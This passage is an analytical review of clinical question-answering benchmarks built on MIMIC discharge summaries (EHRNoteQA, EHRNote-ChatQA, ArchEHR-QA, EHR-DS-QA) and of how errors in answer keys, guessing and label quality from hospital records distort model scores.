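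A hospital would still want to know about unanswered questions, because a system that fails to reply a third of the time is useless until someone fixes it. But failing to reply is a different problem from misreading a chart, and an engineer may be able to fix it in an afternoon. Anyone who publishes EHRNoteQA scores should report the number of unanswered questions alongside them.

#### Mistakes in the answer key

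Errors in the answer key would also lower scores. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 96%. The error rate is unknown, but the clinicians changed 35% of GPT-4's answers, and with only one reviewer per item they could easily have missed some mistakes.

Questions that are truly difficult could produce the same pattern. Patients with three summaries account for 15% of the questions but a third of GPT-4's multiple-choice errors (12 of 36). The model may have mixed up the hospital stays. However, a clinician checking the answer key had to read the same three summaries, so the key may also contain more mistakes for these patients.

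Mistakes in the answer key don't affect every model equally, because GPT-4 wrote the original answers. Clinicians left 624 of the 962 unchanged. If GPT-4 misread a chart while writing an item and the reviewer missed the mistake, it may well misread the chart in the same way when it takes the test, and the judge will mark it correct. A model that reads the chart properly will lose the point.

If a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, and a model answers a share *q* of the other questions correctly and matches a share *m* of the wrong keys, its expected score is (1 − *e*)*q* + *em*. For example, if 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that wrote the keys, answers 97% of the correctly keyed questions correctly and repeats 80% of its own mistakes will score 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.8, or 96.3%. A better model that answers 99% of the correctly keyed questions correctly but matches only 10% of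 the wrong keys will score 95.4%.

These inputs are invented to reproduce the two real scores, so they show only that the better model could come second. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 beat GPT-4-Turbo by 14 questions. That fits a small advantage for the model that wrote the questions, but GPT-4 may also have been better at answering them.

A credentialed team could find out by running several strong models from different companies and picking out the questions on which the models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Two clinicians who hadn't seen the key would then answer those questions from the notes. This might take a few days, since the best models miss only 40 to 50 questions each.

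EHRNoteQA can identify weak models but can't yet rank strong ones. Thirteen of the 24 models in the *EHRNote-ChatQA* results scored between 90.7% and 95.5%. One of them, Qwen3-4B, has only 4 billion parameters and scored 92.3%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. Models in the 2024 comparison were much further apart, with Level 1 multiple-choice scores from 60% to 90%. The 0.78 correlation with clinicians' judgement in that comparison is therefore little evidence of how clinicians would rank models separated by a point or two.

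### Could a model pass without reading the notes?

A high multiple-choice score is evidence of chart reading only if a model can't reach that score from the question and options alone. Random guessing among five options would average 20%, but ruling out two wrong options first would raise the average to 33%, and ruling out three would raise it to 50%.

Some options are still easy to rule out after review. The question about the growth beside the uterus still includes partial removal of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, as an option. In another published item, a wrong option describes a drug's dose as "increased from 150 mg daily to 37.5 mg daily". In a third, about a man's injuries from a fall, one revised option mentions surgery on "her left leg". That option and the next also appear in another patient's item, so this may be a copying mistake in the paper's table rather than in the dataset.

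Running the models again without the notes would directly test how much their scores depend on reading them. There seems to be no published result of this kind for EHRNoteQA. If a strong model scored 95% with the notes and 25% without them, nearly all of its success would come from reading. If it still scored 60% without them, much of the benchmark would be testing medical knowledge and the ability to spot an implausible option. That could also help explain why a medical exam with no patients in it ranked the 2024 models almost as well as EHRNoteQA did.

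## Can models answer in sequence and cite the evidence?

Leading models can answer a series of questions about a patient's chart with very few mistakes, but they are worse at pointing to the part of the record that supports each answer. A doctor who asks why a patient stopped taking a blood thinner has to check the answer before acting on it. If the model doesn't show where it found the reason, the doctor still has to search the notes. Doctors also ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers. If the model names the wrong drug first, its answer to "When did she stop taking it?" will probably be wrong too.

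EHRNoteQA contains single questions and doesn't require evidence. EHRNote-ChatQA adds follow-up questions and requires a source for every answer. In ArchEHR-QA, systems answer patients' questions and cite individual sentences as evidence.

### How researchers built EHRNote-ChatQA

*EHRNote-ChatQA*, which shares several authors with EHRNoteQA, covers 967 MIMIC-IV patients with one to five discharge summaries each. The team started with 200 patients for each number of summaries, so patients with many summaries are much more common in the test than in the database.

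Three physicians and a nurse helped write 80 templates that show how clinicians follow one question with another, ten for each of eight topics such as symptoms, medication and discharge plans. The team gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a patient's notes, with templates as examples, and it wrote a new sequence of questions about that patient. It then wrote one correct and four wrong answers to each question. The team encouraged it to link wrong answers across questions, so that a model being tested that makes an early mistake will later see an option consistent with that mistake.

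Each of these content questions comes with a second question about the source of the answer. Each option gives notes and section headings, such as "Note 2, Brief Hospital Course". The correct option is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer. A wrong option may support only part of the answer or add an unnecessary section to the correct ones. In one published item, the answer is that the neurology team cleared a patient to start daily aspirin. The correct source is the account of the hospital stay. "Discharge Medications" is wrong, presumably because a drug list doesn't show who approved the aspirin.

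Eleven physicians and a nurse reviewed the original 1,000 sequences over three weeks and removed 33. That left 8,036 content questions and as many source questions, with 8 to 20 questions per patient.

Each model receives all of a patient's summaries with the first question, then the other questions one at a time. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation uncorrected.

### Three levels of scoring

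Suppose a model gives these results for an invented patient:

| Content question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What brought the patient to hospital? | Right | Right |
| What did the heart tracing show? | Right | Right |
| Which drug did the doctors start for it? | Right | Wrong |
| Why did they stop the drug at the next admission? | Wrong | Right |
| What did they give instead? | Right | Right |

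The model scores 4 out of 5 on content and 4 out of 5 on sources. It gets both parts right for 3 of the 5 pairs, so its paired score is 60%.

Now suppose that the test has one other patient, with ten pairs, and the model gets them all right. EHRNote-ChatQA combines the two patients' results in three ways:

- Pooling all the pairs gives 13 out of 15, or 87%.
- Averaging the patients' scores gives (60% + 100%)/2, or 80%, because each patient counts equally however many questions they have.
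- Counting only perfect sequences gives 1 out of 2, or 50%.

### What the models got right

The table shows selected results as percentages. The first three numeric columns are calculated over all questions pooled together, and the last two give the share of patients.

| Model | Content | Sources | Both | Patients with every answer right | Patients with every answer and source right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
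| gpt-5.4 | 98.28 | 88.38 | 87.39 | 87.49 | 38.47 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 97.91 | 93.22 | 91.69 | 84.90 | 52.12 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.87 | 78.99 | 76.54 | 73.84 | 17.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.91 | 75.25 | 68.67 | 50.57 | 9.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.84 | 59.13 | 53.57 | 43.85 | 2.48 |
| MedGemma 27B | 88.10 | 70.71 | 63.03 | 43.43 | 5.79 |

All 24 models did worse on sources than on content, by 22 points on average. The source questions also distinguish models that score similarly on EHRNoteQA. Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash on EHRNoteQA but 34 points lower on the source questions. Extra medical training didn't help MedGemma 27B, which did worse than Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model built from the same base.

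Gemini 3 Flash may have beaten gpt-5.4 at citing sources partly because an earlier Gemini model made the first selection of the smallest sufficient set of sections. That selection is partly a matter of judgement, and a newer model from the same company may tend to choose in the same way.

#### More notes and earlier mistakes

Accuracy fell for 23 of the 24 models as the number of discharge summaries rose. The average drop between patients with one summary and patients with five was 8.9 points on content and 5.5 on sources. Longer records give a model more text to search and more admissions to mix up, but they allow harder questions too, such as how a treatment changed over several years.

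Models also did worse after a mistake, answering on average 74.9% of content questions correctly, compared with 83.3% after a correct answer. The team interprets this 8.4-point gap as evidence that mistakes carry over from one question to the next. Some probably do, since the team designed the wrong options to encourage it. But some charts are harder to read than others, and a confusing chart would cause several mistakes in a row even if each question stood alone. Researchers could separate the two effects by replacing a model's wrong answer with the right one before asking the next question. If accuracy then rose to the usual level, the earlier mistake had caused the drop.

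### Why perfect sequences are rare

A model can get most questions right and still produce few perfect sequences. If it gets each pair right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all *n* pairs right with probability *pⁿ*. With the average of 8.3 pairs per patient, this probability is about 0.33 for gpt-5.4, whose *p* is 0.8739, and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The real figures, 38% and 52%, are slightly higher, probably because mistakes cluster. Three mistakes about the same patient spoil only one sequence instead of three. The low share of perfect sequences is therefore not evidence that one mistake leads to another. If that happened, both mistakes would fall in the same sequence, so more sequences would be perfect for the same total number of mistakes.

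The score depends heavily on sequence length. At gpt-5.4's accuracy, a model would complete about 58% of the shortest sequences (four pairs) without a mistake, but only 26% of the longest (ten pairs). The developers could have raised or lowered every model's score by changing the number of questions per sequence. To complete 90% of average-length sequences without a mistake, a model would need to get 98.7% of pairs right.

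Errors in the answer key add up in the same way. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, at random, and patients had an average of 16.6 questions each, a model that made no mistakes would get a perfect score for only about 85% of patients.

The all-correct score also penalizes all mistakes equally, so citing one section too many counts as much as naming the wrong drug, even though a doctor could still check an answer that has an extra citation. In about four in five of gpt-5.4's imperfect sequences, all the content answers were correct and only the sources were wrong.

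The all-correct score is thus a poor measure of clinical reliability, although scoring whole patients is useful. The share of patients with every content answer right is more informative. gpt-5.4 scored 98.28% but made at least one content mistake for one patient in eight. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of those mistakes could have caused harm, which a doctor would still need to know.

### How thorough was the review?

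The reviewers changed 1.3% of the correct content answers that Gemini drafted, whereas EHRNoteQA's clinicians changed 35% of those GPT-4 drafted. Either Gemini wrote much better drafts, or the reviewers checked them less closely, or both.

The workload gives some reason for concern. Each reviewer had about 1,340 questions to check in three weeks, while EHRNoteQA's three clinicians had about 333 each over two months. These counts overstate the difference in effort, because the newer benchmark has many questions about each patient. Each reviewer covered about 83 patients and could check all the questions about a patient after reading the chart once. But only one person reviewed each item, as with EHRNoteQA.

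One published sequence seems to contain a mistake that the reviewer missed. One question asks whether a patient was later hospitalised for a similar problem. The correct answer in the key is a brain haemorrhage about three years after the first admission. An option marked wrong describes another haemorrhage about nine years after that admission, but the key to a later question indicates that this happened too. The next question in the sequence asks about complications "during that admission", so a model that chose the later stay would probably lose points there as well, even though its choice was reasonable.

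Other evidence supports the explanation that the drafts were better. The reviewers changed 5.3% of the correct source answers, about four times the rate for content, so they weren't approving everything. The answers from gpt-5.4, a model from a different company than the drafting model, matched 98.28% of the content key, so few of the key's answers can be wrong unless both models misread the notes in the same way. The content key is probably quite accurate, and the source key less so. A second reviewer could test this by answering the questions for 50 or 100 patients without seeing the key.

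### How ArchEHR-QA uses patients' questions

Choosing between five lists of headings is easier than finding the evidence unaided. EHRNote-ChatQA also tested 23 models on writing their own answers for 200 patients, with gpt-5.4 as the judge, and the models' ranking was similar to the multiple-choice ranking (a Spearman correlation of 0.88 for content and 0.89 for sources). In ArchEHR-QA, which has no multiple-choice options, a system reads a patient's question and an excerpt from a discharge summary, writes an answer of up to 75 words and cites the numbered sentences that support it.

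In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) of the US National Library of Medicine explain how they created the dataset. They knew of no public source that contained both patients' questions and the same patients' records, so they combined posts from an online health forum with discharge summaries from MIMIC. For each post, they used a search program to find ten similar summaries and picked the ones that could help answer the question. They then made small changes to the post to fit the summary.

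The person asking the question is therefore never the patient in the record. This protects privacy and keeps the wording realistic, but the question doesn't always match the record. In one published example, the clinician's version of the question uses "him" for the patient, while the note uses "her".

Each sentence in an *ArchEHR-QA* excerpt is labelled essential (must be cited), supplementary (may be cited) or not relevant (should not be cited). The average excerpt has 26 sentences, of which about seven are essential and five supplementary. A clinician also wrote a reference answer for each case. The current version of the dataset has 167 cases, according to its PhysioNet page (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026).

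### How ArchEHR-QA scores citations

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives an example in which a patient with sludge in the bile duct asks whether medicine could have cleared it without a procedure. The clinical note excerpt has eight sentences. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 are essential, 2 and 8 are supplementary, and 3 and 4 are not relevant. A sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8.

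Strict scoring counts only the essential sentences as correct. Two of the four citations are essential (precision 2/4), and the answer cites two of the four essential sentences (recall 2/4), so F1, which combines precision and recall, is 50%. Lenient scoring also accepts supplementary sentences. Three of the four citations are then correct (precision 3/4), and the answer cites three of the six accepted sentences (recall 3/6), so F1 rises to 60%. The official score uses strict scoring and pools the citations from all cases.

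BioNLP's *ArchEHR-QA 2025* calls this score "factuality", but it is based only on sentence numbers, so an answer can cite the right sentence and still misstate it. Under the rules, the scoring could also ignore sentences with no citation, so a system might add an unsupported claim without lowering its citation score.

A separate "relevance" score averages six automatic measures of how closely the answer resembles a reference text. The overall score is the average of factuality and relevance.

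### The 2025 results

Twenty-nine teams entered the 2025 competition, and the organisers published scores for the 24 that described their systems. They first ranked the teams using preliminary sentence labels, with the question and the essential note sentences as the reference text. Later they corrected the labels and used the clinicians' answers as the reference instead. The ranking changed dramatically:

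| Team | Preliminary rank | Preliminary overall score (%) | Final rank | Final overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMAR | 4 | 49.1 | 1 | 46.9 |
| FK | 13 | 41.2 | 2 | 46.6 |
| unibuc-sd | 10 | 43.2 | 3 | 45.6 |
| Neural | 2 | 51.5 | 8 | 42.2 |
| DMIS Lab | 1 | 53.7 | 19 | 34.1 |

DMIS Lab fell from first to nineteenth mainly because of the new reference text. Its citation score fell only from 58.6% to 52.8%, but its relevance score fell from 48.8% to 15.4%. These changes are consistent with answers that stayed close to the wording of the notes, which the preliminary scoring rewarded.

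LAMAR had the best final citation score, a strict F1 of 58.8%. It cited 72% of the essential sentences, but about half of its citations were to sentences that weren't essential. The organisers' simple system, which asked Llama 3.3 70B for an answer with citations, scored 38.1% overall, beating nine of the 24 teams.

#### Do the scores match human ratings?

Three medical students later rated 2,800 answers that 28 systems wrote for 100 cases. They judged that the answer fully addressed the question in 45.5% of the ratings and didn't address it at all in 23.1% (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026, *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*).

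The best automatic measure compared the meaning of each answer with the clinician's reference answer. It ranked the systems much as the students did, agreeing on about 78% of pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.56). Some measures of similarity to the note sentences did worse than chance, agreeing on about 30% of pairs (tau of about −0.4). A system can repeat the notes accurately without answering the patient's question. These results support the organisers' decision to change the reference text in 2025.

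Citation F1 was a weaker guide, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.39 with the students' ratings of how well the answers used the evidence. The researchers suggest this is because most systems choose their citations in a separate step, so an answer can cite the right sentences without using them well. The ratings were also a rough standard, since an answer passed if the notes supported even one of its statements, and the students often disagreed (a kappa of 0.22).

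### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition split the work into four tasks, which CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, report the best and median scores:

| Task | Test cases | Measure | Best (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the patient's question in up to 15 words | 47 | Similarity to the reference | 31.2 | 25.6 |
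| Find the sentences needed to answer it | 47 | Strict F1 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Write an answer in up to 75 words | 47 | Similarity to the reference | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Match each sentence of a given answer to its evidence | 147 | F1 | 81.5 | 77.5 |

The best score for finding evidence is about 5 points higher than LAMAR's 2025 score. This is a weak sign of progress, because the cases were different and the systems no longer had to write an answer at the same time.

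Systems did much better when they received a finished answer and only had to match it to the notes. Deciding which sentences matter seems harder than recognising what supports a particular statement. Jonker and colleagues, whose system came first in the matching task, report that when finding evidence it selected irrelevant details of a procedure in one case, and in another focused on the diagnosis and missed sentences about treatment. When writing answers, it correctly identified one patient's cirrhosis but added complications that the note didn't support.

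Clinicians disagree about which sentences matter too. When they reviewed the dataset's original sentence labels, they kept 77.1% of them. A final reviewer then kept 84.7% of the clinicians' labels, and more than half of the changes (323) were from essential to supplementary. About 890 sentences ended up as essential. Based on these published counts, the clinicians' strict F1 against the final key would have been roughly between 69% and 85%, depending on what the remaining 253 changes were.

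That range probably overstates how well clinicians perform, because the final reviewer saw their labels before deciding. The best system's 63.7%, measured on mostly different cases, may therefore be closer to what a clinician could achieve than it appears.

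## Can EHR-DS-QA serve as an answer key?

Only a small part of EHR-DS-QA can serve as an answer key. Language models wrote all 156,599 of its question-answer pairs, and a physician checked only 506. The 478 pairs the physician marked correct can support a rough test of whether a model finds facts in a discharge summary. The rest are better suited to training.

### How two small models wrote the pairs

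*EHR-DS-QA* (Kotschenreuther, 2024) describes a one-person project that ran on 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Its generators were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with 13 billion parameters. One such model takes up 26 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, so Kotschenreuther compressed the parameters to 4 bits each. This cuts the size to about 6.5 gigabytes but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

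A program selected EHR-DS-QA's discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV in order of identification number, working inwards from both ends of the list. MIMIC-IV's patient numbers are random, so this comes close to picking patients at random. However, the program took summaries of more than 3,000 tokens from one end only, and it skipped those above 6,000 because they needed too much memory. Only 15% of the summaries in EHR-DS-QA are longer than 3,000 tokens, compared with 53% in Kweon and colleagues' count of 83,571 MIMIC-IV patients who had a single summary of up to 7,000 tokens. The two projects may have counted tokens differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that EHR-DS-QA has far too few questions about long and complicated stays.

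The program then cut the opening of each note, which consists mostly of blanks where the patient's name and dates used to be. If the note listed allergies, the program removed everything before them. This prevented pointless questions about names, but the opening of a MIMIC-IV summary usually also gives the patient's sex, so the text passed to the generator sometimes lacked it.

Next, the generator received the note and instructions to write physician-level questions and answer them fully from the note alone. OpenOrca-Platypus2-13B handled notes under 3,000 tokens, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to longer texts handled the rest. Both models wrote about seven question-answer pairs per note, so the questions cover a smaller share of a long note. Many questions just ask for the contents of one section, such as the discharge diagnoses or the patient's condition on leaving.

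Finally, Kotschenreuther cleaned up the output with a program that changed "Mr. ___" to "the patient" and "Dr. ___" to "the doctor", then deleted any pair that still contained a blank. Dates are also blanks in MIMIC-IV, so this probably removed many questions about when something happened.

The program also deleted every answer that didn't end in a full stop, on the assumption that the generator had broken off mid-sentence. This rule would delete the complete answer "Apixaban 5 mg twice daily" but keep "The patient went home on apixaban.", even if the note listed three more drugs. It probably also reduced the number of list answers, which often have no final full stop. No step removed notes that were too short to ask about, and the shortest summary in the set has three words.

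| | Under 3,000 tokens | 3,000 to 6,000 tokens | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 18,203 | 3,263 | 21,466 |
| Question-answer pairs | 133,562 | 23,037 | 156,599 |
| Pairs per summary | 7.3 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Pairs checked by a physician | 441 | 65 | 506 |
| Judged correct | 418 (94.8%) | 60 (92.3%) | 478 (94.5%) |

### What the physician's check shows

The physician checked 0.323% of the pairs and counted an answer as correct only if it was complete and accurate. A list with one missing drug was wrong, as was a correct answer with an invented detail added. If the note didn't contain the information, the physician accepted an answer to that effect.

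Of the 506 pairs checked, 478 were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.1% to 96.1% for the accuracy of the whole set. If the checked pairs are representative, about 8,700 of the 156,599 pairs are wrong, with a plausible range of 6,000 to 12,300.

Kotschenreuther doesn't explain how the 506 pairs were chosen. The file marks verification note by note, so the physician seems to have checked whole notes, about 70 of them at seven pairs per note. One confusing note can produce several wrong answers, so the interval may understate the uncertainty.

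There is some indirect evidence that the choice of notes was reasonable. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) uses the checked pairs and prints some of the patient numbers. These come from both ends of MIMIC-IV's range, so the physician apparently didn't just take the first notes the program had processed.

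The lower accuracy on long notes could easily be due to chance. At the short notes' error rate, the physician would have found three or four mistakes in the 65 pairs from long notes, and found five. The pairs for long notes also came from a different model, so even a real difference in accuracy might be due to the model rather than the length of the notes.

The check may have overstated the answers' accuracy. Only one physician took part, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured, and that physician saw the generator's answer while reading the note. It is easier to confirm that three listed drugs appear in a note than to notice that a fourth is missing. The physician also judged only whether the answers were right. EHRNoteQA's clinicians rejected questions that no doctor would ask and rewrote unclear ones, but nobody did this for EHR-DS-QA.

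### Why a more complete answer can lose marks

Most of the mistakes were incomplete lists, typically in answers to questions such as "What medications were prescribed upon discharge?" Suppose a note lists apixaban, metoprolol, furosemide and atorvastatin, but the reference answer omits atorvastatin. If answers are scored by drug, a model that names all four has a precision of 3/4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86, while a model that also omits atorvastatin has an F1 of 1.

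An LLM judge doesn't necessarily fix this. AlMannaa and colleagues gave their judge the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the note, so the judge couldn't check whether the patient took atorvastatin. Their main measure, correctness, allows extra information that doesn't contradict the reference, so the complete answer should pass. Their separate faithfulness measure penalises statements that the reference doesn't support, so the complete answer could lose marks there.

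Even a lenient judge can't correct for the second kind of mistake that Kotschenreuther reports, in which the generator sometimes wrote that the note didn't contain the information when it did. A model that finds the information then contradicts the reference answer and is marked wrong. Invented facts were rare.

As with EHRNoteQA, errors in the answer key limit the score of even the best model. With 5.5% of the reference answers wrong, a model that reads every note perfectly and never repeats the generator's mistakes scores 94.5%.

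A worse model can outscore a perfect reader. A model that gets 97% of the correctly keyed questions right will do so once it repeats more than about half of the generator's mistakes. That could well happen if a developer trained a model on most of EHR-DS-QA and tested it on the rest, because the model would learn to leave items out of lists and would score higher for doing so.

The average error rate also doesn't show whether some types of question have more mistakes than others. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 506 checked questions asked for lists and that these accounted for 20 of the 28 mistakes. Then one in five lists would be wrong, compared with about one in 50 other answers. A hospital that cared mainly about medication lists would be relying on the least accurate part of the key.

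### Why the generator did so well on its own questions

Kweon and colleagues tested OpenOrca-Platypus2-13B, the model that wrote 85% of the pairs in EHR-DS-QA. It correctly answered 79% of the open-ended questions on Level 1 of EHRNoteQA, where patients have up to 3,000 tokens of notes. On notes of similar length in EHR-DS-QA, the physician accepted 95% of its answers, although a compressed version of the model wrote them.

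The most likely reason is that the model wrote the questions itself. Suppose a note contains ten facts that a clinician might ask about, and the model interprets eight of them correctly. A clinician's question could concern any of the ten, so the model will be right about 80% of the time. When the model writes its own questions, they will mostly concern the eight facts it interpreted correctly, so it will get nearly all of them right and its score won't reflect the two it missed.

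Other differences between the two tests contribute. About half of the Level 1 questions in EHRNoteQA concern patients with two summaries, while every EHR-DS-QA question comes from one. The markers also differed. But GPT-4, a much stronger model, drafted EHRNoteQA, and clinicians still changed 35% of its answers, some of them only because the question had changed. The weaker model used for EHR-DS-QA appears to have made mistakes in only 5.5% of its answers, and easier questions are a more plausible explanation for this than better reading.

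A correct answer key can therefore still make a poor test. If the questions cover only the details that a small model from 2023 extracted from a note, they can't show whether a newer model extracts more.

### Training or testing?

Kotschenreuther built the set mainly to train models with about 1 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary office computer, to answer questions about medical records. Kotschenreuther cites OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, where training on examples that included questions, answers and source passages roughly halved the amount of made-up information. The set's size suits this purpose, and a 5.5% error rate is less damaging in training than in a test, though a model may still learn to shorten lists.

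The dataset's page also lists validation and testing as possible uses, and warns that the wrong answers could mislead people who use the dataset for training or evaluation.

Few researchers seem to have used EHR-DS-QA. PhysioNet's counter shows 244 views of the dataset, and no published model seems to have been trained on it. Developers now have larger alternatives, such as MIMIC-IV-Ext-Instr, released on PhysioNet in September 2025, which has 450,000 examples that GPT-3.5 generated from MIMIC-IV.

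Only one study, by AlMannaa and colleagues, appears to have used EHR-DS-QA, and it did so to test models. They kept only the 478 pairs, from 70 patients, that the physician had marked correct. They gave four open-weight models either no notes, the note behind the question, or all of the patient's notes. An LLM judge graded each answer from 1 to 5, and they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average correctness scores on EHR-DS-QA and on open-ended EHRNoteQA.

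| Model | EHR-DS-QA, no notes | EHR-DS-QA, right note | EHRNoteQA, no notes | EHRNoteQA, right notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 26.7 | 63.5 | 7.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 64.8 | 9.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.2 | 59.1 | 0.7 | 76.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 24.2 | 61.3 | 2.7 | 82.0 |

Reading the note added only 37 to 40 points on EHR-DS-QA, compared with 63 to 79 on EHRNoteQA. Guessing explains this difference better than memorisation, which is how the team interprets the smaller models' higher scores without notes. Both sets come from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, so memorised notes should help on both. An answer with a single correct claim earns 25 points, and a model can often earn them by guessing that the patient went home in stable condition. Some reference answers also state that the information is missing, and a model with no notes is quite likely to give the same answer.

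The guessing problem is worse in multiple choice. On EHRNoteQA's multiple-choice questions, the same four models scored between 51% and 59% without any notes and between 77% and 90% with the right ones, so much of the higher scores may not come from reading the notes.

The scores with the right note are also odd. Qwen2.5 32B is a much newer and stronger model than the two that wrote the answer key, yet it scored only 59 on questions that those two models had answered correctly. It also did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Differing instructions may partly explain this. Kotschenreuther had asked the models that wrote the key for complete and detailed answers, while AlMannaa and colleagues asked for a single short sentence. Their judge took marks off for missing facts, so a model could lose points for being brief as instructed.

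AlMannaa and colleagues also blame noise in the data and ambiguous reference answers for a dip in scores among patients with 8,000 to 16,000 tokens of notes. One example is a question about a patient's final diagnoses, which was clear when it was generated from a single summary. But the patient had three admissions, each with its own list of diagnoses, so a model that received the full record could reasonably give the wrong list. In another example, a model gave a patient's blood pressure as a range where the reference had one value.

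### Which pairs are fit for testing

The 156,093 unchecked pairs aren't fit for scoring models. Using so many gives a false sense of precision, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key. With all the pairs, the margin of error on a score of 90% would be about 0.15 points either way, while the key could be off by more than 5 points. Developers can still use the pairs to check that their software runs, or as a source of draft questions for clinicians to answer from scratch.

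The 478 accepted pairs can serve as a narrow test of whether a model can find a stated fact in a single, fairly short note. The model should receive only the note that the question came from, since the question may otherwise be ambiguous, and the judge should see that note too. A team should also publish the model's score when it isn't given the note, so that readers can tell how much of the result comes from reading. At a typical score of 65%, 478 questions give a margin of error of about 4 points, and probably more because they come from only 70 patients. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

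Dropping the 28 rejected pairs makes the test slightly easier, because the generators failed most often on long lists. Repairing them would be better. A clinician could probably add the missing drugs and diagnoses in a day, while a second clinician answers a sample of the 478 accepted questions without seeing the key.

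## How accurate are labels taken from hospital records?

Labels taken from hospital records are often incomplete, and different parts of the record often disagree, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer. For some of the most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III, up to 35% of the billing codes may be missing. In a sample of MIMIC-III notes, more than a quarter of the statements that researchers checked didn't match the database's tables.

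Developers use labels from hospital records because they already exist for every patient. By one estimate, paying two professional coders to recode every MIMIC-III discharge summary would cost about $316,000 and take 115 weeks. But hospital staff made the records for other purposes, and those purposes affect how well they work as an answer key.

| Source of the label | Why the hospital recorded it | What can go wrong |
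|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | To get paid and to report statistics | Busy coders miss conditions |
| Final diagnoses in the discharge summary | To tell the next doctor what needs attention | Clinicians leave out long-standing conditions |
| Table entries | To order drugs, report tests and monitor patients | Times and values differ from those in the notes |
| A section of the note, used as a reference text | To inform another clinician or the patient | The writer knew things that aren't in the text given to the model |

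### Billing codes

After a patient goes home, a coder reads the notes and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the version MIMIC-III uses, 401.9 means high blood pressure with no further detail. Coders may not infer a diagnosis from a test result, so a low haemoglobin level doesn't justify the code for anaemia unless a clinician recorded anaemia as a diagnosis. Coders must also complete a minimum number of cases each day.

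Many researchers have trained models to assign these codes automatically, using the hospital's codes as the answer key. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated how many codes are missing from that key. They used the list of discharge diagnoses that appears in 92% of MIMIC-III's discharge summaries. A program called MedCAT searched each list for conditions covered by the 400 most common codes, and the team counted a possible omission whenever it found a condition that the hospital had not coded.

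A qualified coder and a doctoral student then checked up to ten possible omissions for each code, 1,580 in all. They judged that MedCAT had identified the diagnosis correctly in 88% of them, and the team dropped the codes that failed this check. Among the ten most common codes, the share of missing cases ranged from 0 to 35%. High blood pressure, the most common code, had 3,312 possible omissions (16%).

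The number of missing codes rose with the length of the diagnosis list (a correlation of 0.50), but the number of codes that coders had assigned was only weakly correlated with list length (0.17). The sickest patients therefore tend to have the least complete labels, which fits Searle and colleagues' explanation that coders are short of time.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Some apparent omissions of sepsis may be cases where the coder found the specific infection elsewhere in the note and used a more precise code. But the method missed any condition that appeared only outside the diagnosis list, and it could not detect incorrect codes.

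When a diagnosis code is missing, a model's correct prediction counts as an error. If 100 patients have high blood pressure but coders recorded it for only 84, a model that identifies all 100 has a measured precision of 84%, because the other 16 count as false positives. A model trained on the same codes may also learn to omit the diagnosis.

A missing code can be even less informative. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* found allergy codes for 2,211 MIMIC-IV admissions, but the discharge summaries list at least one allergy for 169,595. A test that treated a missing code as "no allergy" would have the wrong answer for nearly every patient with an allergy.

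### Final diagnoses

Developers can avoid the coders' omissions by using the diagnoses that clinicians list in the discharge summary, but these lists are much shorter. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* reports an average of 3.3 listed diagnoses per stay in MIMIC-IV, compared with 12.4 billing codes. Clinicians mostly list what matters for the patient's next appointments, so a long-standing condition may appear only in the medical history. Searle and colleagues looked up the three most common codes in MIMIC-III and found a matching entry in the diagnosis list for only 25% to 39% of the cases that coders had recorded. The diagnosis lists and the billing codes each contain conditions that the other lacks.

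The two lists are also worded differently. Only 4% of the clinicians' diagnoses in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* exactly matched the official title of one of the patient's billing codes. Approximate matching raised this to 45%. Many of the remaining differences were in wording or grouping rather than obvious errors. For example, a clinician might write "pneumonia with sepsis" on one line where the coder used two codes. Whoever marks a model's answer then has to decide whether "pneumonia" alone is right, wrong or half right.

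### When the notes and the tables disagree

Tests such as EHRSQL take their answers from the tables, which staff and machines fill in as they order drugs, report test results and monitor patients. In *EHRCon*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared 105 MIMIC-III notes with 13 of the database's tables. For each fact in a note, such as a white blood cell count of 10.0, trained annotators searched the tables for a matching entry. If even one detail differed, they labelled the fact inconsistent. They didn't assume either source was right, because both can contain errors.

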